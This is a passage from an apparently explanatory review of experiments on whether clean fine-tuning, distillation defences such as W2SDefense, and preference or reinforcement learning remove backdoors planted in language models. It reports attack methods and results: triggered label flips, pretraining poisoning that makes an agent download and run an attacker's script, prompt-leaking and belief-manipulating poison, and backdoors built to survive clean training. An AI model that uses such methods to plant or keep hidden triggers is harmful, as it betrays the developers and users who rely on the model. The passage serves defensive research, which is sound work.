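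The paper does not give a clean model's error rate on the rewritten reviews, which would be the best control. The results of the paper's own defence are a rough substitute. The defence reduced the letter trigger's success rate to between 2% and 7% but left the sentence-structure trigger's at 14% to 17%. If it removed both backdoors, the ordinary error rate on rewritten reviews is about 15%. LoRA would then have left almost no sign of the sentence-structure backdoor in LLaMA3 and Vicuna, and a small remainder in Qwen2.5. But the defence may have worked less well on the sentence-structure trigger, in which case more of that backdoor remained after LoRA.

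Zhao, Gan and colleagues suggest that this trigger is weaker because the same sentence structure may occur in the clean training data. For example, a positive review that opens with a subordinate clause pairs the trigger with a correct answer. Training on such reviews would help correct the backdoor, whereas the trigger "mn" would almost never appear in clean data.

Ordinary error cannot explain the ASR of 78% to 95% on AG's News, because only some of a clean model's mistakes would fall in the backdoor's target category, which is one of four. The trigger may have lasted longer there because of the task or because of the source of the poisoned data. The poisoned data for film reviews came from IMDB, while that for AG's News seems to have come from the same collection as the clean data. In the earlier comparison, poisoning with the same data set instead of a substitute raised the trigger's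 ASR after LoRA on film reviews from 71–79% to 98–99%.

### Small models in which clean training worked

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found that clean training could almost eliminate a simple backdoor. They trained three small models on SST-2 film reviews, with 2,000 poisoned examples making up 40% of the data. Each poisoned example paired a string of rare tokens with the reply "sorry, I cannot answer that." They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews from the same data set.

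| Model | ASR before clean training | ASR after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% |

The team then trained the models on maths problems and programming tasks, mixing in clean film reviews for the two larger ones. After this stage, the ASR was 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2% in LLaMA3.2-1B. All reported rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each test used 100 prompts, too few to rule out a low but nonzero ASR.

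The paper attributes the decline in the smallest model to a conflict between the clean and backdoor gradients, which had a cosine of 0.20. But under the one-step formula, a positive cosine means clean training should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. The formula requires gradients with respect to the weights, but the team measured them with respect to the final layer's outputs. So the cosine doesn't explain the decline.

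The same study tested the weight-editing attack BadEdit in its original set-up. After clean training, its ASR went from 53% to 54% in one of the two larger models and from 49% to 53% in the other, which the paper counts as complete persistence. If the planted output was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would give it for about half of a balanced set of reviews, so these figures would be weak evidence that the models had a working backdoor.

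Zhao, Wu and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its ASR after LoRA was 98.7%, compared with 0% in the experiment by Cui and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in many respects.

| | Cui and colleagues | Zhao, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before clean training | 46% | Above 90% |
| ASR after clean training | 0% | 98.7% |
| Weights trained on clean data | Apparently all | LoRA, rank 512 |
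| Learning rate | Not reported | 0.0002 |
| Passes over the clean data | 3 | 5 |
| Poisoned examples | 2,000, from SST-2 | 1,000, with IMDB as substitute data |
| Trigger | Ten rare tokens | "mn" |
| Planted output | A refusal sentence | The label "negative" |

The backdoor in the experiment by Cui and colleagues was much weaker to begin with. This can't be the only reason it disappeared, because the ASR for LLaMA3.2-1B started at 87% and still fell to 4%. Training all the weights probably helped remove the backdoor, as it did for LLaMA3 and Vicuna in the other study. But in that study Qwen2.5-7B kept an ASR of 81% after what was apparently full fine-tuning.

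The planted output may matter as much as the training method. If it is a refusal, each clean review makes it less likely on every prompt, with or without the trigger, because the review trains the model to answer "positive" or "negative". In the one-neuron model, this corresponds to lowering b. If the planted output is "negative", it is also the correct answer for about half of the clean reviews, so training on them does not make it less likely overall.

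The published results don't show which difference was decisive. Researchers could find out by planting a refusal backdoor and a label backdoor of equal strength in separate copies of one model, then trying to remove each with LoRA and, separately, with full fine-tuning, at several learning rates.

These results concern simple triggers. Cui and colleagues also show that an attacker can optimise a backdoor to survive clean training almost intact.

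### From labels to open-ended answers

The classification tests were favourable to the defender. The clean data came from the backdoor's own task and often contained thousands of examples of choosing between the same two labels. Most of the letter and sentence triggers still worked after LoRA fine-tuning. A company that adapts a chat model with LoRA therefore can't assume that the training has removed a backdoor.

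A low attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning a classifier is weaker evidence about assistants than about other classifiers. Clean film reviews cover nearly everything a sentiment classifier does, but no ordinary fine-tuning set covers everything people ask an assistant to do. Full fine-tuning of an assistant on reviews might remove a backdoor that affects how it handles reviews and leave another that affects how it handles computer code.

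High figures do not carry over exactly to assistants either. An insult is almost never a correct answer in an assistant's training data, so clean examples may discourage insults in a way that they don't discourage the label "negative". The radiology experiment shows that a backdoor can survive LoRA in a model that writes text, but the planted output was one fixed sentence. A backdoor that inserts security holes into programs has to produce different code for each request, and the classification experiments did not test how well clean training removes such behaviour.

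## Purification with a small clean teacher model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues, who found that LoRA training on clean data left most simple backdoors working, also proposed a way to make that training more effective. Their method, W2SDefense (W2S is short for "weak-to-strong"), uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student is the backdoored model, and the teacher is a much smaller model that has never had the backdoor. Developers usually distil a large teacher into a small student.

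Earlier work on image classifiers also used distillation against backdoors. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small clean data set and uses it as the teacher. The student then learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. Because the teacher started as a copy of the backdoored network, it may still have part of the backdoor. W2SDefense avoids this problem by training a separate teacher.

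### How W2SDefense trains the large model

The defender first fine-tunes every weight of a small teacher model, usually BERT, on clean data for the task. BERT's final hidden state, the list of numbers its last layer produces for an input, is 768 numbers long in the standard version, compared with 4,096 for a large student model such as LLaMA3-8B. The defender therefore adds a linear layer that converts the teacher's hidden state to the student's length.

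The defender then freezes the teacher and trains the poisoned model with LoRA on clean examples. For an input x with correct label y, the loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{KD}} + \gamma L_{\text{FA}},$$

where α, β and γ set the weight of each term. In their usual forms, the terms are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_s(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{KD}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{\kappa}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_s^{\kappa}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{FA}} = \lVert h_s(x) - h_t(x)\rVert^2 .$$

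The subscripts s and t mark the student and the teacher. Cross-entropy ($L_{\text{CE}}$) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the student to predict the correct label. The distillation term ($L_{\text{KD}}$) brings the student's label probabilities closer to the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The temperature κ divides the models' scores before they become probabilities, which makes confident predictions less extreme. The feature-alignment term ($L_{\text{FA}}$) is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's final hidden states.

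These terms differ greatly in how much they change the student on a clean input. Suppose a film review is positive, and the student scores "positive" 4 points above "negative", while the teacher scores it 3 points above. The student already gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, so the cross-entropy gradient on the score difference is only 0.018. At a temperature of 4, the student's probability is 0.731 and the teacher's is 0.679, so the distillation gradient is 0.013, the difference between them divided by the temperature. Both gradients are small because both models already classify the review correctly.

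The alignment term starts out large even when the two models give the same answer, because the student's earlier training did not teach it to match the teacher's 4,096-number hidden state. If the two hidden states have the same length r and point in unrelated directions, their squared distance is about 2r². Reducing this distance requires reorganising the student's last layers, and every clean example provides a gradient for doing so. Plain fine-tuning provides no such gradient once the model fits the clean data.

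### Results on classification and writing tasks

The table shows the ASR after W2SDefense for all three triggers and data sets. On film reviews, plain LoRA left the ASR of the "mn" trigger above 90%, and clean accuracy was about 96% with either method.

| Clean data | Trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Letters "mn" | 2.2% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
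| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 15.6% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| CR | Letters "mn" | 6.2% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| CR | Fixed sentence | 17.9% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| CR | Sentence structure | 15.8% | 9.0% | 15.8% |
| AG's News | Letters "mn" | 7.1% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| AG's News | Fixed sentence | 8.7% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| AG's News | Sentence structure | 37.6% | 46.8% | 16.4% |

On film reviews, the letter trigger's remaining ASR was close to the models' ordinary error rate of about 4%. Clean accuracy was at most 3 percentage points below that of plain LoRA across the whole table. The method also worked when the attacker had poisoned SST-2 itself instead of a substitute dataset, with an ASR of 4% to 7%.

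Three results on AG's News are clearly worse, and ordinary error is unlikely to explain them. The paper suggests that backdoors are harder to unlearn when a task has more than two categories, but that can't be the whole reason, because the letter trigger's success rate fell below 10% in all three models on the same four-category task.

ONION, a defence that deletes words a separate language model rates as out of place, reduced the ASR of the letter trigger to between 16% and 22% on film reviews. It barely affected the fixed sentence, which consists of ordinary words and kept an ASR of 81% to 93%. W2SDefense does not need to detect the trigger in the input, so it has an advantage against natural-looking triggers.

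Zhao, Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 on two tasks that require more than a label. In radiology summarization, the ASR was 95.6% after LoRA and 0.2% after purification. Summaries of untriggered reports stayed about as good, as two measures of overlap with reference summaries rose slightly and one fell. In mathematical reasoning, the ASR fell from 90% to 3%, while clean accuracy went from 47.2% to 46.2%.

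In a two-label task, a low attack success rate (ASR) means that the model labels triggered reviews correctly, because the only other label is the correct one. In summarization, the model could have a low ASR and still write bad summaries of triggered reports, and the paper gives no quality score for those summaries.

The team also tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The attack success rates (ASR) were 4.5%, 6.4%, 2.2% and 3.4% respectively, with no sign that the method worked less well on larger models. However, the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for LLaMA3, and its main results list an ASR of 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. This looks like a copying error, though the ASR is below 10% either way.

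A company can't tell whether its downloaded model has a backdoor, so it would have to run the defence on clean models too. In three models without a backdoor, W2SDefense didn't lower average accuracy on film reviews, which was 0.12 points higher than after plain LoRA.

### The alignment term does most of the work

The team removed parts of the loss in turn and measured the ASR of the fixed-sentence trigger on film reviews.

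| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy and alignment | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All terms | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Copying the teacher's answers removed little of the triggered behaviour, as expected from the worked example, because the student already gave nearly the same answers on clean reviews. Copying the teacher's hidden states removed most of it. For LLaMA3 and Vicuna, the full method was 4 to 5 points worse than alignment without distillation, although its clean accuracy was 0.7 to 0.8 points higher. Once alignment was in place, distillation clearly helped only in Qwen2.5.

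These results don't show whether the student needs the teacher's learned representations. Alignment might work simply because it forces the student's hidden states to change, in which case almost any target would work. Replacing BERT with GPT-2, an older text generator, as the teacher gave an ASR of 0% to 4.6% for the letter trigger, so the choice of teacher does not seem critical. A more direct test would align the student to one arbitrary fixed vector for positive reviews and another for negative ones. If the ASR fell just as far, the defender would not need a teacher.

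### How a teacher that never sees the trigger could help

The teacher and the student both receive only clean inputs during this training, so the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger "mn". The argument that clean data provides little training signal for changing triggered behaviour therefore applies here too. The training can affect the backdoor only by changing parts of the network that clean and triggered inputs share.

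A small model shows how this could happen. Let the final hidden state be

$$h = s\,a + r\,b,$$

where s is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and r is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output layer computes the score c · h and answers "positive" if it is above zero. In the poisoned model, let a = (1, 0), b = (−3, 0) and c = (1, 0). A positive review scores 1 without the trigger and −2 with it, so the trigger makes the model answer "negative".

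Suppose the teacher puts positive reviews at (0, 1) and negative ones at (0, −1). Alignment then moves a to (0, 1) but leaves b unchanged, because r is zero on every clean input. If the output layer adjusts so that c becomes (0, 1), a triggered positive review scores 1 and gets the right label. The trigger still shifts the hidden state by (−3, 0), but the output layer now gives that direction zero weight.

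The outcome depends on details that clean data does not determine. If the output layer learns the new direction but also keeps the old one, so that c is (1, 1), the triggered review scores −2 and the backdoor still works. The backdoor also survives if the trigger changes s from 1 to −1 in an earlier layer, because the model then treats the review as negative before alignment has any effect. In a real network, changes to shared weights would also alter b.

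Even in the favourable case, the backdoor in this model is suppressed rather than removed, because the trigger still affects the hidden state. One of the paper's own experiments also suggests suppression. When W2SDefense used prompt tuning instead of LoRA, the ASR of the letter trigger fell to between 9% and 20%. Prompt tuning does not change the original weights, so they still contained the backdoor, and removing the learned prompt would bring it back. The same holds for LoRA as long as the learned matrices stay in a separate file.

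Zhao, Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on the information bottleneck. This principle says that a good internal representation Z keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input X. In symbols, training should make

$$I(X;Z) - \lambda\, I(Z;Y)$$

small, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and λ sets the balance. They argue that aligning the student with a clean teacher makes its features more informative about the correct label.

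That can be true while the backdoor still works. Mutual information is an average over inputs, and the clean data contains no triggered inputs. A classifier could label every clean review correctly and every triggered review as negative. On clean data with equal numbers of each label, its answers would carry one bit of information about the correct label, the maximum possible. Even if one review in a thousand contained the trigger, the figure would fall only to about 0.994 bits. The compression half of the principle has the same limitation, because a model can discard information that varies among clean inputs and still detect a trigger that never occurs in them.

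### A second group's results

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, tested W2SDefense against six backdoor attacks to compare it with their own method. Their backdoored models were versions of BERT, so they did not test whether a small teacher can correct a much larger student. The table shows the average ASR on film reviews, OLID (a data set of offensive and inoffensive tweets) and news items.

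| Data set | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | W2SDefense | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96% | 67% | 27% | 2% |
| OLID | 98% | 84% | 18% | 1% |
| AG's News | 99% | 60% | 3% | 1% |

W2SDefense again did much better than plain fine-tuning, but on film reviews it was far less reliable than in the original paper. A fixed-sentence trigger still had an ASR of 55.6% on film reviews, compared with about 10% in the larger models. On AG's News, the same kind of trigger stopped working completely, and the ASR of a sentence-structure trigger fell to 0.4%. News was the harder case in the original paper, so this reversal is further evidence against the number of categories being the cause.

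The difference could come from the models, the attacks or the settings. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so the rerun may understate how well W2SDefense works. Both papers used attacks published before the defence existed, so neither shows how well W2SDefense would work against an attacker who expected it.

### Later methods that need no separate teacher

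*BeDKD* uses the poisoned model as its own teacher, which would not normally remove the backdoor. When Wu and colleagues distilled the poisoned model into a copy of itself on clean film reviews, the average ASR was still 93%. So they find some of the poisoned examples in the original training set. To do this, they train another copy on clean examples with wrong labels, much as Zhao, Gan and colleagues did to detect triggers. Inputs that this copy and the poisoned model still label the same way are probably poisoned.

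Training then alternates between batches of clean examples, which move the student's outputs towards the poisoned teacher's, and batches of suspected poisoned examples, which move them away. With 320 clean examples per category and 32 suspected poisoned ones, this brought the average ASR on film reviews below 2%. Raising the number of clean examples per category from 80 to 640, while keeping the poisoned examples at 32, increased the ASR of a writing-style trigger from 2% to 10%. The extra clean examples diluted the poisoned ones, which were responsible for removing the backdoor.

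*DUP* also detects poisoned inputs and trains the student to diverge from the teacher on them, without using an external clean model. Both methods suit a developer who still has the poisoned training set, but not a company that downloaded only the weights, because it has no poisoned examples to detect.

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the defender first recovers the trigger. The method applies to models that write by filling in masked positions instead of adding one word after another. A frozen copy of the poisoned model serves as the teacher and receives only inputs without the trigger, on which it behaves normally. The student learns to give the teacher's predictions whether or not its own input contains the trigger. With τ(x) again standing for the triggered prompt, and D for the difference between two sets of predictions, the loss has the form

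$$D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,p_{\text{student}}(\tau(x))\big) + \beta\, D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

with β set to 1. These terms correspond to the two conditions in the definition of removal by Kim and colleagues. The method is corrective training in which the model supplies its own good answers, so the defender needs neither labels nor a clean model. It does need a trigger close enough to the real one.

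Other recent methods change what the teacher passes on or use no teacher. *MBTSAD* (2025) matches attention patterns as well as the hidden states of every layer, so it constrains more of the network than W2SDefense does. However, it compares the models layer by layer, so a small BERT could not teach a large LLaMA this way without further changes. *Lethe* (2025) adds benign knowledge to the model's parameters without fine-tuning the backdoored model directly. *P2P* (2025) is designed for developers who must train on data that may be poisoned. They add their own harmless triggers, tied to substitute labels.

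### What the defender must already have

W2SDefense requires access to the large model's weights, which rules out models that a company can use only through an online service. It also requires a teacher without a backdoor. Evidence is mixed on how readily a poisoned teacher passes its backdoor to its student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors mostly do not pass to the student, but built some that do. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) warns that backdoors may spread between models through distillation and urges developers to use teachers they trust.

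The small model must also be able to learn the task from the available clean data. If it can learn a classification task well enough, the company may not need the large model at all. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an ordinary BERT trained on clean data classified 94% of news items correctly. The large models reached 90% to 93% after W2SDefense, although the two papers may have used different test items. A company that only wanted to sort news could train the small model and discard the suspect one. On film reviews, the large models scored 94% to 97%, compared with BERT's 92%.

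No single clean data set or small expert model covers everything a general assistant does, such as answering questions, writing code and declining dangerous requests. A small trusted chat model could serve as the teacher, but it would give worse answers on many prompts, and aligning the large model with it might remove some of the large model's extra ability. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested the method on one defined task at a time, so their results do not show how much ability would be lost or whether a backdoor outside the teacher's task would survive.

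## Experiments that poison pretraining or instruction data and then train on clean data

Zhao, Wu and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. An attacker who can only publish text on the web would have to poison the pretraining data instead. The developer would then train the model on a lot of clean text and several sets of assistant data before anyone used it.

Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning takes much less compute than poisoning pretraining data, but it makes the backdoor the last thing the model learns, after it has already been trained to behave as an assistant. Poisoned pretraining documents are mixed with clean text and followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and usually changes it far more than a company's own adjustments do. To see how these stages affect a backdoor, researchers have to poison a model early and keep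 training it.

### More pretraining on clean text

The 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues ended with pretraining, but the team studied later clean training in Pythia-6.9B. They resumed Pythia's pretraining from a published checkpoint at the halfway point. They added documents in which a three-word Latin trigger comes just before a switch from English to German, and continued until the ASR was close to 100%. They then returned to the original clean text for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of Pythia's full pretraining run).

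The attack success rate (ASR) declined slowly, probably for the reason given in the gradient argument. A model that already continues English text in English has little to learn about which language to use from more English text, so the gradient from clean data for that choice is small.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean documents. All three backdoors began with nearly the same ASR but declined differently. One weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. Because the ranking depends on when the backdoors are tested, a single number such as a half-life can't describe how persistent a backdoor is. With only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about which features of a mixture affect persistence.

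They also tested late poisoning by training Pythia on five batches of poisoned text at step 142,000 of 143,000, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so a backdoor that lost 10 points between clean steps 10 and 100 would lose about another 10 by step 1,000.

In the one-neuron model, the logit on triggered prompts also falls with the logarithm of training time once the clean error is small. This similarity is only suggestive, because the Pythia curve covers fewer than 1,000 steps. The learning rate was also near its minimum by then, which limited how far clean training could move the weights.

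### Harmless instructions after early poisoning

Clean data was much more effective at removing the backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model that Souly and colleagues had trained to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In one version of the experiment, they began fine-tuning with all the poisoned examples and an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals. They then trained the model only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples used.

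The harmless instructions contained neither the trigger nor any harmful questions, so they were clean data, not examples designed to correct the backdoor. A similar quantity of clean data had almost no effect when the team mixed the poisoned examples throughout it. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 then barely changed the attack success rate, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. Clean data appears to remove this backdoor only when the model trains on it after the poisoned examples have ended.

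Another of the team's measurements suggests how harmless instructions could have done this. When they fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that it refused rose from 6% to 29%. Under their rule for composing data sets, those examples would have included no harmful questions. If ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more inclined to refuse, it will comply with fewer harmful requests, with or without the trigger. In the one-neuron model, this corresponds to lowering b. The team did not test this explanation.

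The order of the data also mattered, though Souly and colleagues could not explain why. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor partly survived when they came before the clean data, but the model never learned it when they came after. With 100 or more poisoned examples, poisoning at the end worked very well.

It thus seems that clean training made the model harder to poison later but could not completely undo the same poisoning once it had happened. In line with this, cutting the earlier clean data from 10,000 examples to 1,000 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed afterwards to plant the behaviour. The team suggests that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to values that make the planted behaviour harder to learn. A test that only adds clean data after the poison would not detect this effect.

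### Training against the planted response

Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, using 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers then removed most of the planted behaviour, so undoing most of it took about as many examples as planting it. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, but Souly and colleagues think it probably changes few parameters, which could make a backdoor planted through it easier to remove.

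In the Pythia models, 2,000 corrective examples did more to remove the backdoor than 1,700 steps of pretraining on about 1.7 million clean passages. Some of these models first went through instruction training on 52,000 general examples, but this made little difference to the final result.

A model that has learned never to write German will have an ASR of zero even if the trigger still affects its internal state. The test also assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to train against. Developers know this when the backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, since ordinary safety training pairs such requests with refusals. They would have no such data for a backdoor whose behaviour they had not anticipated.

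Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic post-training. In an appendix, they write that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but they base this on the test with English answers, which does not cover the gibberish backdoors in their larger pretraining experiments.

### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

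An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), did take poisoned models through post-training. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, and applied DPO using the same data sets. The table shows the results for the four behaviours they planted.

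| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private (context extraction) | Yes | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more text than a hand-written attack did from clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
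| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact (belief manipulation) | No | Persisted, with a consistent bias towards the planted answer |

Belief manipulation has no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject, so it is not a backdoor. But its persistence shows that post-training can leave pretraining poison in place when the new data is mostly unrelated to the planted content.

The gibberish backdoor was the most robust. It also survived when the team reduced the share of poisoned tokens from 0.1% to 0.001%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

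The jailbreaking backdoor probably failed because the safety training directly countered the behavior it was meant to produce. The poisoned documents used harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and the safety training used preferred answers from the same collection. A model fresh from pretraining often continues a harmful request instead of refusing it, so safety training has a large error to correct, and the correction can carry over to prompts with the trigger. The same model almost never writes gibberish without the trigger, so training on clean conversations has almost no gibberish to correct.

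Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. Each had only 5% of the training that the original developers gave models of the same design, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. After safety training, the trigger still often made the model's answers to harmful requests incoherent, so the jailbreak's failure does not show that safety training erased everything the model had learned from the poisoned documents.

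The team counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. For most attacks, they could not reliably measure success before post-training, because a pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format. The results therefore show that some effect of the poisoning survived, but not how much of each backdoor post-training removed.

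### A later test with a full pipeline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used more realistic post-training than the earlier study. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The attacker again controlled 0.1% of the tokens. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

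All later training used clean data. The team first fine-tuned all the weights on about 144,000 examples, including about 15,000 safety examples, with the rest split about equally between general instructions and terminal tasks. They then applied DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. In separate tests, the trigger was either a rare string of characters or a file path that contained an AI company's name and could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the average ASR per attempt over three training runs.

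| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
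| File path | 4 billion | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in the largest model from 4% to 49%, but it did not necessarily strengthen the link between the trigger and the command. The pretrained model had not learned the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands, so it could hardly show the behaviour until fine-tuning taught it that format. Fine-tuning may even have weakened the link while making it visible.

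Hu and colleagues emphasise the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, which is harder for a defender to keep low than the per-attempt rate. For the file path in the 4-billion-parameter model, this share was 92.7% at the end of training. It matters if an attacker's trigger turns up repeatedly, but the per-attempt rate is closer to the ASR in most other studies. Models without the poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

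Some of the results are evidence against a general claim that pretraining backdoors survive. After supervised fine-tuning, the per-attempt attack success rate for the file path in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.9% to 33.9% across three runs of the same recipe. With poisoned documents written another way, the average success rate over 32 attempts stayed below 4% at every stage.

Larger models had higher success rates throughout. The team attributes this to larger models retaining a rare association better through post-training, but these models may instead have learned the association better in the first place. Measurements taken before fine-tuning can't distinguish these explanations because the behaviour was barely visible then.

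These experiments also qualify the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. In a single run of the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents. After post-training, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with all the poison. An attacker may need far more documents to make a model execute a command after post-training than to make it produce gibberish at the end of pretraining.

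The 2024 study, the work by Souly and colleagues and this one share some authors, including Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, so they are not fully independent. The new pipeline is much smaller than a commercial one. It also lacks a stage that many developers now include, in which they continue pretraining on selected high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how that stage would affect the poison.

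### Backdoors that enter after pretraining

By contrast, clean training lowered the measured attack success rate (ASR) when Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in finished coding models. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the model produce a command that sends a file of secrets to the attacker. The ASR was 100% before clean training. After 3,000 updates on successful software-repair sessions, it was 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Later reinforcement learning changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

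These models could already issue commands before clean training began, so the test could measure the backdoor at full strength from the start. The previous experiment lacked an informative starting point, and it also used different models, triggers and clean data. The rise in that experiment and the fall in this one therefore don't show that pretraining backdoors are inherently more durable.

A backdoor planted through instruction data can also disappear from a model's outputs during later training stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 2% of the harmful requests, or 90 examples, raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Clean preference training, with either DPO or reinforcement learning,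 then reduced the ASR to near zero in every model.

The preference data contained better and worse answers to harmful requests, so it trained the model against the backdoored behavior. For the DPO test, the team also poisoned only 0.5% of the harmful requests, about 22 examples, so the backdoor may have been weaker at the start. Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated.

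Safety training was less successful at removing the backdoor in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues, 2026). In decentralised training, several participants each hold and update some of a model's layers. The attacker controlled the second of four parts of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and altered its weights while the group fine-tuned the model on financial conversations. The attack did not require changing the training data. Afterwards, the model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger.

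Blagoev and colleagues then trained the whole model on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with safe answers, and the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of prompts. The same kind of data removed the jailbreaking backdoors in the other studies, and here it came from the collection the attacker had used. When the attacker inserted the same weight change in a different way, however, the safety training erased the backdoor, so even within this one small model the outcome depended on how the attacker had planted it.

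## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Clean preference training and reinforcement learning barely affected the command backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted, but brought the attack success rate of Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreaking backdoor close to zero. Much of the difference comes from the training data, which was closer to the planted behaviour in Sanderson and colleagues' study. Both methods also compute their updates differently from supervised fine-tuning, which can make them less effective at removing a backdoor even when the data covers the planted behaviour.

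### Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model only on answers it has just produced, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on good answers that someone else wrote, however unlikely the model was to produce them. If the prompts never contain "copper lantern", a model with a backdoor that makes it reply "Ask someone else" to that phrase never gives that reply during training, so the scoring rule never penalises it.

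Putting the trigger into the prompts does not always solve this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

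Suppose a defender knows the trigger, puts it into a question, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "Ask someone else". If the model writes eight answers and all of them are "Ask someone else", every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. Each reward minus the mean is also 0, and standard GRPO sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient, so the model learns nothing from these answers.

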